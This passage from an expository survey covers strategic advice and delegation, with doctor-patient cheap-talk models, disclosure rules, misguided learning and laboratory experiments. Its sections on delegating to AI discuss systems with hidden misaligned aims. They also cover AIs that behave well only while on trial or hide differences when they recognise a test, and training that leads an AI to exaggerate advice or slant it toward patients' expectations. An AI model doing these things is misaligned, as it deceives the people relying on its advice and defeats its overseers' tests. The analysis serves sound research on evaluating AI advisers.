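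A correction that is too large can be worse than none. If a patient subtracts 0.1 from the recommendation of a doctor with no bias, the patient's loss is 0.01, the same as from following the uncorrected recommendation of a doctor whose bias is 0.1. The subtraction helps only if the true bias is above 0.05. Likewise, treating scans as 60% reliable is better than trusting them fully only if their true reliability is below 80%.

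Past cases could reveal the size of the bias if someone later established the best treatment for each knee. The fee-earner's recommendations would be 0.1 too high on average. The overconfident doctor's would have no average error, because she goes too far upwards about as often as downwards. A reviewer would have to look at her high and low recommendations separately to detect her overconfidence. The best treatment would average 0.74 for the knees where she recommended 0.9, and 0.26 for those where she recommended 0.1.

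### Patients who take advice at face value

A doctor may know that some of her patients allow for the fee and others don't, without knowing which is which. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, study an adviser in this position. With probability α, the person she advises is naive and believes her report. Otherwise that person understands her incentives. Where the scale leaves her enough room, she reports

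θ + b/α

If b = 0.1 and half of the patients are naive, the doctor adds 0.2. The patients who are not naive subtract 0.2 and choose θ, which is 0.1 below what she wants. The naive patients choose θ + 0.2, which is 0.1 above what she wants. If she exaggerated slightly more, the naive patients would move further from her ideal and the others would move closer, and the loss and the gain would cancel. The fewer naive patients there are, the more she exaggerates before the risk of overshooting with one of them deters her.

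Because the scale ends at 1, she can't add 0.2 when θ is close to the top, so she gives almost the same high report for every θ above 0.76. The table applies Ottaviani and Squintani's formulas to b = 0.1.

| Share of naive patients | What the doctor adds | Loss of naive patients | Loss of the others | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.009 | – | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
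| 30% | 0.33 | 0.087 | 0.004 | 0.029 |
| 0% | Coarse messages only | – | 0.031 | 0.031 |

When every patient is naive, the outcome is the same as under delegation, except that the doctor can't go above 1, which is why the loss is 0.009 rather than 0.010. When only 30% are naive, the naive ones lose more than the 0.083 they would lose by never seeing a doctor.

Teaching patients about fees therefore has mixed effects. A patient who learns to see through the exaggeration when half of the others are naive cuts his loss from 0.035 to 0.001. But as more people learn, the doctor exaggerates more and reveals less, which hurts the remaining naive patients and those who already understood. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the adviser's bias may be better than educating her audience. Their conclusion depends on which equilibrium people play. They show that the coarse equilibria of the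 standard model can survive when few people are naive, although those equilibria require rather implausible reactions to unexpected messages.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani consider an adviser, such as a stock analyst, who speaks to a whole market and cares only about its average response. If there is no upper limit to what she can report, she exaggerates until the average response is exactly what she wants, however few investors are naive. In the standard model, a bank would want to separate its research from its investment business, because the conflict of interest only makes its research less informative. But a bank that can mislead some of its customers may prefer to keep the conflict, which is a reason for rules that require the separation.

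Exaggeration also creates a problem for honest advisers because, as Kartik notes, people who expect inflated reports will discount truthful ones too. In the example with equal numbers of naive and other patients, if an honest doctor said 0.5, the naive patients would choose 0.5 and the others would choose 0.3.

Naive people can also make mistakes when advisers disclose a range of values. Deversi's theory predicts that an adviser who may be facing a naive person will choose a range that sets her apart from worse types but is vague at the upper end. Some participants in the accompanying experiment misread such ranges. Requiring precise figures reduced disclosure but increased the information conveyed overall, particularly to naive people.

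### When the patient is unsure about the adviser's motives

A patient may understand incentives but not know whether their doctor earns a fee. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) find that if investors have any doubt about whether an analyst shares their interests, she cannot reveal everything she knows, even if she does share them. Under certain conditions she can credibly convey bad news about a stock, but never good news.

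Investors can trust a negative report on a stock more than a positive one, because an analyst who wants to push the price up has no reason to say the stock is worth little. A positive report could come from either a biased analyst or an honest one. Similarly, patients can believe a doctor who says that a knee needs hardly any surgery, whether or not they know about her fee. Investors in this model make no systematic mistake, since they allow for the chance that the analyst is biased. As a result, they also discount good news from an honest analyst.

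Telling patients about the fee may not solve this. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that in many cases both sides do better if the adviser's bias stays hidden. The effect is clearest when biases run in opposite directions. Suppose half of the doctors earn a fee for surgery (b = 0.3) and half earn one for exercises (b = −0.3). If patients know which kind of doctor they have, neither kind can convey any information, and the patient loses 0.083.

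If patients don't know which kind of doctor they have, the doctors can say "high" or "low". A patient chooses 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low". The surgery-minded doctor says "high" when θ is above 0.2, and the other only when θ is above 0.8. The patient's loss falls to 0.058, and the doctor's own loss falls from 0.173 to 0.090. Because a "high" could come from the doctor who dislikes surgery, the patient acts on it, but not so strongly that the surgery-minded doctor always wants to say it. The example relies on the two groups of doctors being balanced and having opposite biases.

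Disclosure of motives can also backfire when the adviser can hide evidence but not fake it. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who may have no information, and finds that disclosure hurts the decision maker if the bias is small. A decision maker who knows which way the expert leans is more suspicious of silence, and so makes a worse decision when the expert really knows nothing. In the earlier example with an interim bias of 0.5, a patient who knew the direction of the doctor's bias chose −0.15 after silence. A patient who thought either direction equally likely would stay at 0, which is the right choice if the doctor has found nothing.

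### Mistakes and blind spots on the patient's side

The adviser may also know about an error in the decision maker's beliefs. Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, give the example of a company that is considering a new factory and cares only about profit. It consults an expert who cares only about sustainability. The expert designs an investigation that ends in a recommendation, and the company knows how the investigation works. But the company wrongly treats profit and sustainability as unrelated.

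In their example, the project has a 65% chance of being sustainable, a 40% chance of being profitable and a 30% chance of being both. The company mistakenly multiplies the first two figures and puts the chance of both at 26%. A company with correct beliefs would make the right decision 60% of the time, the same as if it simply rejected the project. The mistaken company is right 64% of the time, because it is more sceptical of advice to go ahead and the expert therefore has to make that advice a better guide to profit.

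The same mistake can do harm if the two qualities tend not to go together. Suppose the chance that a project is both sustainable and profitable is only 20%, while the separate chances are still 65% and 40%. A company with correct beliefs is again right 60% of the time. A company that assumes the joint chance is 26% follows advice it should reject and is right only 50% of the time, so it would be better off without the expert. These cases fit Senkov and Kerman's general result that the error helps if it makes the company underestimate how often it and the expert want the same decision, and hurts if it makes the company overestimate this.

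A patient may also be unaware of some treatments. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a decision maker who lets an adviser choose from a list of permitted actions. She can list only actions she has heard of, but before seeing the evidence, the adviser can tell her about others.

Their formulas show what the fee-earning doctor with b = 0.1 gains from this. A patient who knew every treatment would let her choose anything up to 0.9, which reduces the patient's expected loss from 0.0100 with no limit to 0.0087. But if the patient has never heard of the treatments around 0.9, the doctor mentions everything except those between about 0.82 and 0.98. The patient would like to set the limit at 0.9, but 0.98 is as close to 0.9 as 0.82 is, so the patient has no reason to refuse it. The patient's expected loss is then 0.0095, so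 about two-thirds of the benefit of the limit disappears.

This differs from ordinary uncertainty. A patient who could imagine the missing treatments but did not know whether they were available would permit every treatment up to some limit, and the gap would not help the doctor in this way. Auster and Pavoni also consider letting the adviser propose further actions after she has seen the evidence. This benefits the decision maker under some conditions, but it gives the adviser a reason to mention fewer options at the start.

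In an earlier survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors, Auster and Pavoni found that less knowledgeable investors reported being offered fewer products, and more extreme ones. This matches the model's prediction, but the data are self-reported, and advisers may have other reasons to offer these investors fewer products.

### Why experience may not correct an error

A doctor who has treated hundreds of patients may still not have discovered her own errors. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, examine why an overconfident person's error can persist, and even grow, as they gain experience. This happens when a disappointing result has two possible explanations and the person is sure that one of them is wrong.

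Suppose a patient's result depends on the doctor's skill, on the patient's capacity to recover F, and on how well the treatment matches that capacity:

result = skill + F − (treatment − F)²

The best treatment is therefore F. A doctor starts with the correct estimate of F for her patients, but overrates her own skill by 0.2. She treats a large group of them exactly as she should, and their results are 0.2 worse than she expected. Because she does not doubt her skill, she decides that they recover less well than she had thought. She lowers her estimate of F by 0.17 and treats the next group less intensively. (The remaining 0.03 she puts down to having chosen the wrong treatment.)

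The new treatment is wrong, so the results get worse. If she relies each time on her latest group of patients, her estimate is 0.23 too low after the second group and 0.25 too low after the third, and it settles at about 0.28 too low. The results then match what she expects from such patients, so she has no reason to change anything. Her error about herself did not affect her treatment at first, but it led her to misread her results and form a mistaken view of her patients, which now harms them.

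More cases of the same kind would not help her find the error, but she could find it by comparing her results with those of colleagues who give similar patients the same treatment, because any difference would then come from skill. The doctor who is certain of her scans is easier to correct, if she eventually learns what each knee needed. One wrong scan would prove that she isn't always right, and a record of all of them would show her the 60%. If nobody follows up the patients, she can stay certain for her whole career.

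## Delegating to an AI whose beliefs and aims are both uncertain

A patient can usually find out where a doctor trained and who pays her. He has less information about an AI system that reads scans and chooses treatments. He may not know how good its estimates are, what its training has led it to favour, or what it could do once it is in charge.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to decide whether to delegate to an AI when one is unsure of its *accuracy* (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its *values* (what it aims for) and its *reach* (the actions open to it). The decision maker either hands over the decision or makes it without the AI's help, so taking the AI's advice is not an option in this framework. The numbers below are new calculations unless a source is named.

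### Trusting an AI with every decision

Suppose the AI shares the patient's values and has the same options. He should let it make every decision only if, whatever the options are, he expects its choice to be at least as good as any he could make himself. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call the corresponding attitude to its beliefs *total trust*. Take any quantity X and any threshold t. If the patient learned that the AI's estimate of X was at least t, his own estimate would have to be at least t as well:

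E(X | the AI's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

Dorst and colleagues proved that, when values are shared, totally trusting an AI is equivalent to being willing to delegate every decision to it. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the AI to be more accurate than oneself, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof of this result.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with the knee example, where surgery is better in state a and exercises are better in state b. The patient thinks the two states are equally likely, and the AI's beliefs depend on which state is true.

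| True state | AI's probability of a | AI's probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so the patient expects 0 from either. In state a, the AI values surgery at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and exercises at −0.6. In state b, it values surgery at −0.8 and exercises at 0.8. It therefore chooses the right treatment in both states, and the patient expects 1 from delegating.

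He totally trusts this AI without agreeing with its probabilities. If he learned that it put the chance of state a at 80%, he would be certain of a, because the AI gives that figure only when a is true. The AI is underconfident, so it would turn down some risky operations that he would accept if he knew what it believed. But he would never do better by deciding without it.

Overconfidence is more harmful. Suppose another AI always puts the chance that surgery is better at either 90% or 10%, equally often, but favors the better option only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the patient gains 0.2 by delegating. Now suppose an operation gains 1 if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, while doing nothing gives 0. At 90%, the AI expects a gain of 0.6 and operates, but the true expectation is a loss of 0.6. Since it operates half the time, the patient loses 0.3 on average by delegating,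 so he can trust this AI with some decisions but not all.

### When the AI's values may also differ

Herrmann and colleagues then let the AI's values differ from the decision maker's. They assume that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the possible decisions include bets on any combination of events. Under these assumptions, they prove that delegating every decision requires agreement on every choice. If the patient would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, the AI must prefer it too. And if the AI thinks one event is more likely than another, the patient must think it at least as likely once he has learned the AI's beliefs and values.

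Even a trivial difference in values violates this condition. Suppose an AI values using one manufacturer's implants as much as saving the patient a cent. If a rival sells an identical implant for half a cent less, the AI will still choose the more expensive one. That half-cent loss violates the condition just as a ruined knee would, so we can infer little about how much harm an AI would do from its failure to meet the condition.

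It also doesn't help if an AI's errors in belief and aim cancel in one decision, because they may not cancel in another. Che and Kartik's doctor, who believed in surgery but earned more without it, agreed with the patient when the signal had a weight of 0.5. With a better signal, weighted 0.9, she would want 0.4 less surgery than the patient.

Part of the strictness comes from assuming that the AI is certain of its own beliefs. Under that assumption, total trust already requires the patient to adopt the AI's probabilities exactly, even when the patient and the AI share values. The AI in the two-state example is uncertain of its own beliefs, because in state a it gives a 20% chance to state b, where its beliefs would be different.

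Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show that the requirement weakens when the range of decisions is narrow. A person thinks the chance of rain is 50%. She will be able to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, but does not yet know its price, x. The AI shares her values and will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the AI is so underconfident that rain is certain if its estimate is 60% and impossible if its estimate is 40%.

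| Price of the ticket | When the AI buys | Expected gain if the AI decides | Expected gain if she decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Always | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − x |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Only when it will rain | (1 − x)/2 | 0.5 − x |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Only when it will rain | (1 − x)/2 | 0 |
| Above 0.6 | Never | 0 | 0 |

Delegation is never worse than deciding alone, and it is better at prices between 0.4 and 0.6. She and the AI would still disagree about some bets. At a price of 0.9, for example, she would buy if she knew that the AI's figure was 60%, but the AI would not.

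This disagreement makes delegation worse than deciding alone only if the bet depends on the AI's beliefs. If someone offered her a ticket at 0.9 that was valid only when the AI said 60%, she would accept it and expect to gain 0.05, but the AI would refuse it. The theorem's proof relies on decisions like this, which must be rare in practice.

She would do even better to ask the AI for its forecast and decide for herself, because she could then buy exactly when it was going to rain, whatever the price. Knowing how an adviser errs is more useful to someone who makes the decision herself than to someone who delegates it, as with the sincere doctors in the four-case table.

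### Trusting an AI with one kind of decision

For a particular kind of decision, Herrmann and colleagues suggest comparing how much the person and the AI would each lose through mistakes, averaged over the problems likely to arise. They work this out for gambles that one can only accept or reject. If both would face the same gambles, this ranks them the same way as comparing their expected payoffs.

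One of their examples is a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, with equal probability. A person who wants to maximise her expected money leaves it shut, since opening it would lose her $12.50 on average. An agent learns one amount that is not in the box and then decides whether to open the box. Unlike her, the agent values gains and losses by their square roots, so it considers losing $400 only four times as bad as gaining $25 is good.

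If the agent learns that the box does not contain $25, the remaining amounts average −$25, so the person would want it to stay shut. The agent opens it anyway, because it values those outcomes at −20, 10 and 15, which have a positive average. Despite such mistakes, the person gains $22.92 on average by delegating. She would gain $29.17 on average if the agent had the same information but shared her values, so the misalignment costs her $6.25.

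Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee for the agent and conclude that the principal should still delegate. This appears to be wrong. Their main text and appendix give different scores for the example, and a direct calculation shows that she would lose about $27 on average after paying the fee. She should pay no more than $22.92.

Another of their examples isolates the effect of reach. A person and an agent have the same beliefs and values, but she can open three kinds of box and the agent can open five. The two extra kinds contain only gains. If all the available kinds are equally common, she makes an average of 0.67 per box on her own and 1.90 by delegating. Wider reach can also do harm. If it led the agent to lose an extra 130 on one box in a hundred, delegating would lose its advantage.

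When an AI's reach differs from that of the person delegating to it, Herrmann and colleagues' scoring rule subtracts gains from losses. But the rule counts a missed gain twice, once as a loss and once as the absence of a gain, so it can lead the person to reject an agent that would produce a higher expected payoff. Comparing expected payoffs directly avoids this problem.

The same approach can show whether doubts about an AI's beliefs or its aims matter more. In Che and Kartik's model, let the patient's prior variance be 1, which is also his expected loss if he decides alone. Suppose the AI's signal has a weight of 0.9, and the patient thinks its μ and its b are each centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If he delegates, his expected loss is 0.1 from the remaining uncertainty about the knee, 0.01 from the AI's possible difference of opinion and 1 from its possible difference of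 preference. The total is 1.11, which is more than 1, so he should decide alone. Learning that the AI shared his prior would reduce the loss only to 1.10, but learning that it shared his aims would reduce it to 0.11. If the signal's weight were only 0.1, doubts about the AI's beliefs would add 0.81 to the loss, almost as much as doubts about its aims.

If the stakes are low and the decision comes up often, the person can also learn by trying both arrangements. Herrmann and colleagues report simulations in which a standard learning rule usually settled on the better one. They note that this method is less suitable when a single mistake could do great harm. The method also assumes that the AI behaves consistently, but an AI might behave well only while on trial.

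### Human delegates and algorithms

In Xu's model, the AI only makes a prediction, and any delegate is human. One of Xu's examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the highest risk scores automatically trigger an investigation and social workers decide the other cases.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the agency and a wrong one 0, so it wants to investigate whenever maltreatment is more than 50% likely. A social worker values correct decisions the same way, but each investigation also burdens her by 0.4, so she investigates only above 70%. The algorithm estimates an 80% chance of maltreatment in one case, and she also has a private clue. The table shows what happens if the agency lets her decide.

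| How often her clue is right | Probability of maltreatment after a reassuring clue | Correct decisions if she investigates above 70% | Correct decisions if she investigates above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 63% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 31% | 90% | 90% |

Without the delegate, the agency would investigate and be right 80% of the time. If the delegate has a clue that is right 70% of the time, delegation is harmful because she doesn't investigate, even though the clue is too weak to justify that choice. Xu proves that a better-informed delegate can make worse decisions in this way, and that greater misalignment never helps the agency. Misalignment can help in Che and Kartik's model and in *Optimally Biased Expertise* because it makes the adviser learn more, but in Xu's model the delegate's information is fixed.

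An algorithm can also direct people to evidence without recommending anything. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study algorithms that pick out a few facts about each case for a person to consider. Their main model assumes that the designer and the user have the same aims and prior. They mention wrong beliefs and misaligned preferences as an extension but do not analyse it. They suggest highlighting may still work reasonably well there, because the algorithm can choose which facts to show but cannot alter them. A misaligned designer could still mislead people by omitting the most important facts, like Che and Kartik's doctor who hides a scan.

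### Why choices may not reveal their cause

A social worker may investigate too rarely because she finds investigations burdensome or because she believes maltreatment is less common than the agency does. Suppose one worker finds investigations burdensome and investigates only when the agency's probability of maltreatment is above 70%. A colleague who shares the agency's aims, but whose initial odds of maltreatment are three-sevenths of the agency's, will also investigate exactly when the agency's probability is above 70%. The two workers will therefore make the same decisions, whatever clues they receive.

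Ilinov and colleagues show that the problem remains when advisers choose what to learn. Their first theorem is that a suitable prior can produce any overall frequencies of choice, so an adviser who favors certain actions will choose exactly like some other adviser who has a different prior and no such preference. An observer who sees only how often each action follows each state therefore can't work out both beliefs and preferences.

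In the earlier example, a patient who put the chance that surgery was better at 80% did best to delegate to a doctor who put it at 67%. A doctor who shared the patient's 80% prior but had a preference for exercises worth 0.28, where choosing the right treatment is worth 1, would choose each treatment exactly as often as that doctor in each state. This equivalence depends on each treatment being either right or wrong. Ilinov and colleagues give an example with other payoffs in which no prior can reproduce the effect of the best preference.

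*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person as a *reward function*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal what the person wants. A doctor who always recommends surgery may want surgery and pursue it well, may want to avoid surgery and always do the opposite of what she wants, or may want nothing and act from habit.

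Unlike the ambiguity in Ilinov and colleagues' model, this one may remain even if the observer sees the person act in many different situations. Choosing the simplest explanation may not resolve it, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd explanations are among the simplest. The habit explanation requires little more than a list of what the doctor does, whereas a realistic account has to describe her aims and her biases separately. They also argue that reversing both the aims and the planner gives an explanation about as complex as the original. These arguments depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and they present the results as only semi-formal.

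Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they reason, because behaviour alone cannot supply them. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about humans, but the mathematics applies equally to an AI. It is less clear that the assumptions we make about one another would be right about an AI.

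### When the cause matters

For a single fixed task, the patient may not need to know whether an AI's bias comes from its beliefs or its aims. If the AI already has its evidence and will make the decision, his loss depends on its interim bias. A remedy for one cause may even correct a bias that comes from the other. Ilinov and colleagues show that payments for choosing particular actions can make up for an unsuitable prior. In the example, paying the doctor at 80% a bonus of 0.28 for choosing exercises would make her choose exactly as the doctor at 67% does.

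Whether an AI differs in opinion or in preference matters when the task changes. Suppose one AI has a difference of opinion of μ = 1 and another has a preference bias of b = 0.5. When the signal has a weight of 0.5, delegating to either adds 0.25 to the patient's loss. The AI with the different opinion adds only 0.01 at a weight of 0.9 but 0.81 at a weight of 0.1, while the AI with the preference bias adds 0.25 at every weight. A developer who had tested both on cases with moderately good evidence would have no reason to prefer either, and could be badly wrong about how the AI with the different opinion would perform on cases with little evidence.

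A false belief may also be limited to one subject, while a preference can affect very different tasks. An AI that overrates knee surgery may still give good advice about diet, but one that favours a company's products may give biased advice about anything that company sells. Better data could correct the first AI, but the developer of the second would have to change what its training rewards or limit what it can do.

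### Three tests

Xu calls for experiments that separate biased preferences from mistakes in using an algorithm's predictions. The models suggest three ways to look for the difference.

The first test is to supply better evidence and see whether the gap between adviser and patient shrinks, as it should if only their priors differ and treatment comes in degrees. This test is weaker for yes-or-no decisions, because the two social workers respond to every clue in the same way and would both decide correctly if the evidence were conclusive.

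An adviser may also keep disagreeing because it misreads the evidence. Guo and Spiess used data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area to simulate a person estimating each home's value and other features. The simulated person's average error was 1 on their scale with no facts and 0.16 with ten facts that an algorithm had picked for each home. With all 43 facts, the error rose to 0.24 because the person drew mistaken conclusions from some of the extra facts. The algorithm knew each home's reported value when it picked the facts, but a real adviser usually wouldn't know it.

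The second test is to change the stakes. A fixed preference for one option matters less as the value of a correct decision rises. If correct decisions became three times as valuable to both social workers, the one who finds investigations burdensome would investigate above 57%, while the one who thinks maltreatment is rare would still investigate only above 70%.

The next table uses Ilinov and colleagues' model to apply this test to the two doctors who made the same choices. The first figure in each cell is the share of patients needing surgery for whom the doctor chooses surgery, and the second is the share of patients needing exercises for whom the doctor chooses exercises.

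| Value of the right treatment | Doctor who doubts surgery (67% prior) | Doctor who likes exercises (80% prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97%, 13% | 72%, 66% |
| 1 | 94%, 63% | 94%, 63% |
| 2 | 98%, 92% | 99%, 90% |

If the stakes double, the two doctors behave almost alike because both investigate thoroughly. Their behavior differs much more if the stakes halve. The doctor who doubts surgery then sees little point in investigating and nearly always chooses surgery, which she still thinks is more likely to be right. The other doctor's liking for exercises now counts for more, so she chooses them much more often. By the patient's estimate, she is right only 71% of the time, compared with 80% if he just had surgery. The bonus that corrected the doctor at 80% would therefore do harm if it stayed the same when the stakes fell.

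The third test is to *see what the adviser chooses for itself*. The salaried doctor would choose surgery for her own knee, but the fee-earner might not. A tester could ask an AI for forecasts that no one will act on, or give it a budget and a task and see which products it picks. If it recommends one product to customers but uses another for the same purpose, a false belief about quality does not explain the difference well. It is less informative if the AI uses the product it recommends, because an AI that simply likes a product may also use it for its own tasks, and one that recognises the test may hide the difference.

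All these tests require assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, such as that the adviser learns from evidence and that its preferences stay the same when the stakes change. Agreement among several tests would be stronger evidence than any single result, but it would still depend on such assumptions.

### An AI trained on how people receive its advice

An AI could also learn to distort its advice even if it has no false beliefs about the subject and nobody gave it an aim that conflicts with the patient's. This argument is based on how training works, not on experiments.

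Suppose an AI always estimates the best treatment θ correctly, but patients discount its reports as they did the overconfident doctor's, giving them a weight of 0.6. When 0.7 is best for them, the AI has to report 0.83 for them to choose 0.7. Training that rewards good results for patients will therefore reinforce exaggerated reports, even if the AI never planned to exaggerate.

If patients notice the exaggeration and discount the reports further, the next round of training will favour larger exaggerations, until the reports reach the end of the scale. If patients gave a report a weight of 0.36, even a report of 1 would lead them to choose only 0.68. The AI would then report 1 for every knee that needed more than 0.68, and patients could no longer tell those knees apart.

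Training on immediate approval could produce the opposite distortion. Suppose patients rate advice partly by how close it is to what they expected, and the report with the best rating lies 40% of the way from the truth to that expectation. An AI that correctly estimates 0.7 will say 0.62 to a patient who expected 0.5 and 0.54 to a patient who expected 0.3. Either answer alone would look underconfident, but an AI that merely lacked confidence in its estimate would tell both patients the same thing. A tester could look for this distortion by changing only the AI's information about the patient's expectations.

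Such an AI fits neither category well. Its estimate of θ is correct, so it has no difference of opinion with the patient about the knee. It acts as if it had a preference about how people react to its reports, but that preference may have nothing to do with the treatment they get.

It also matters when the AI adapts. If it adjusts its reports during a conversation, it can respond immediately when a patient corrects for a pattern in them, as a strategic doctor would. If it changes only when its developers retrain it, a patient who knows the pattern can correct for it until then, provided the reports are detailed enough. The correction may stop working after the next round of training if that round uses data on how patients responded.

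## Laboratory experiments on advice, confidence and self-persuasion

Experiments can test two assumptions in the models, that advisers slant their reports as far as is in their interest and that what they want does not affect what they believe. A patient can only guess what a doctor believes and wants, but an experimenter can set an adviser's pay and reward her for stating her beliefs accurately in private.

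### Advisers with something to gain

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory. Average payoffs were very close to those in the model's most informative equilibrium, but senders revealed more about the true state, and receivers relied more on their messages, than the theory allows.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarizes 25 years of evidence and reports that other experiments have found much the same. Advisers convey less as their interests move away from the decision maker's. But they tend to add something to the true figure, like the doctor with some naive patients in Ottaviani and Squintani's model, rather than send the vague messages that the theory predicts.

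Advisers may reveal too much because they dislike lying or because they don't think many steps ahead. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Taiwanese participants played a game with five possible states and a simpler one with three. They overcommunicated in both, but came closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. This suggests that they overcommunicated partly because the best strategy was hard to work out, since a dislike of lying should matter in both games. Advisers may also become less candid with practice. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private information about their own preferences reported to one receiver. The senders exaggerated more and more over time, until communication broke down.

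Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, varied whether clients knew about a consultant's bias. Forty students at Indiana University played consultants and forty played clients. One of two projects, A or B, was good and would pay the client, while the other would pay nothing. The consultant knew which was good and recommended one of them. The client could choose either project or a safe alternative worth between $0 and $10. If the client chose the safe alternative, the consultant earned nothing. The good project paid $10, except in the last treatment, where B paid only $5 when it was good. The table covers the last five of the ten rounds in each treatment.

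| Consultant's pay | Recommends A when B is good | Recommends B when A is good | Clients accept A | Clients accept B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 for either project | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| $10 for A, $5 for B | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| $10 for A, $5 for B, but the client is unsure of this | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| $8 for either, but the client is unsure of this | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| $8 for either, and B pays the client less | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

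When clients knew that the consultant earned more from A, they discounted the advice too heavily. Consultants lied rarely enough that A was worth $6.80 on average when they recommended it. Clients who cared only about average earnings would have accepted the recommendation whenever the alternative was worth less than that, which was 68% of the time. The actual clients accepted it only 45% of the time. Risk aversion may explain part of this caution.

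Consultants who had no reason to prefer either project gave worse advice when their pay was hidden from clients. They knew that clients would be suspicious of a recommendation of A, so they recommended B about half the time when A was the good project. The overall share of correct recommendations, calculated from how often consultants lied, was about 90% when clients knew the pay was equal, 73% when they knew it favoured A, and 66% when they didn't know whether it was equal or favoured A. Li and Madarasz found that hiding biases can help, but their clearest case had biases in opposite directions, whereas every biased consultant in this experiment leaned towards A.

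The last row shows that equal pay is not enough to make advice honest. Consultants recommended A because clients were already inclined towards it.

The experiment has only four sessions, which Chung and Harbaugh treat as four observations. The treatments always came in the same order, so some of the increase in lying may reflect learning. Because the consultants knew which project was good, the results concern only differences of preference.

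*Delegation based on cheap talk* (Zhang and Bayer, 2022) studied a decision maker who could hand over a task. Participants in groups of three each spent seven minutes adding up sets of two-digit numbers. One of them could then replace her score with what one of the other two would score on a second attempt, in return for paying that person a bonus worth four correct answers. The other two both wanted the bonus, so in theory their claims about their first scores should have been uninformative.

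Almost half of the applicants who had to state an exact score told the truth, and the others exaggerated only modestly, but the decision makers ignored the information in these claims. They made better use of claims given as a range of scores or as free text. Compared with exact scores, the groups' total earnings were 11.8% higher with ranges and 15.8% higher with free text. With exact scores, the choice of delegate depended partly on the gender and ethnicity shown by the applicants' avatars. The applicants had just done the task themselves, so their false claims were probably lies rather than honest misjudgments.

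### Honest advisers who misjudge themselves

Grabova (2023), in *Confidence and Communication*, removed the conflict of interest. Her 474 participants at a Berlin laboratory worked in groups of two experts and a decision maker. The payment was the same for all three, and they were more likely to earn it if the decision maker judged accurately whether the advice was right.

The two experts first took a reasoning test. The higher scorer then received the correct answer to a question with two possible answers, while the other received a random answer. Neither knew which he had. Each chose whether to pass his answer on to the decision maker, who saw only one answer. If both experts or neither chose to, the computer picked one of their answers at random. The group therefore did best if only the higher scorer passed his answer on.

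Grabova changed the experts' confidence by changing the difficulty of the test, because people tend to overrate themselves relative to others on easy tests and underrate themselves on hard ones. Participants who took the easy version put their chance of having the higher score at 63% on average, compared with 37% for the hard version. Two further treatments used the hard test. In one, the expert whose answer reached the decision maker earned an extra €2, and in the other, the experts learned who had scored higher. The last column of the table is a new calculation from Grabova's results.

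| Treatment | Better expert speaks | Weaker expert speaks | Only the better expert speaks | Chance that the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 51% | 49% | 28% | 76% |
| Easy test | 98% | 67% | 33% | 83% |
| Hard test, reward for being heard | 67% | 60% | 31% | 77% |
| Hard test, experts know who did better | 100% | 17% | 83% | 96% |

Picking one of the two answers at random would be right 75% of the time. After the hard test, the experts' own decisions about who should speak led to the right answer barely more often.

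Greater confidence made both experts speak more, but the effect was larger for the better ones, who had been too modest. The improvement came mainly from avoiding the worst outcome, in which only the weaker expert spoke. That outcome occurred in 26% of groups after the hard test and about 2% after the easy one. The best outcome was hardly more common after the easy test. The participant numbers imply that it occurred in 14 of 43 groups, compared with 12 of 43 after the hard test.

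The experiment compares overconfidence with underconfidence, so it does not show that overconfidence is better than accurate self-knowledge. Telling the experts which of them had done better helped much more than raising their confidence. The experts also couldn't exaggerate, so the experiment does not test Kawamura's prediction that overconfident advisers will overstate what they know.

The €2 reward introduced a mild conflict of interest into the same setting. It raised the share of experts who spoke from 50% to 64%, and speaking depended less on how confident they were. The advice was about as accurate as without it. Grabova did not combine the reward with the easy test, so we can't tell whether confidence and the wish to be heard reinforce each other.

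### Confidence that pays

Grabova's experts had nothing to gain from overrating themselves, but Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave some participants a reason to do so. In Munich, 288 participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they were among the top two in their group. Before any interviews, all participants privately estimated their probability of being in the top two, with a prize that rewarded accuracy.

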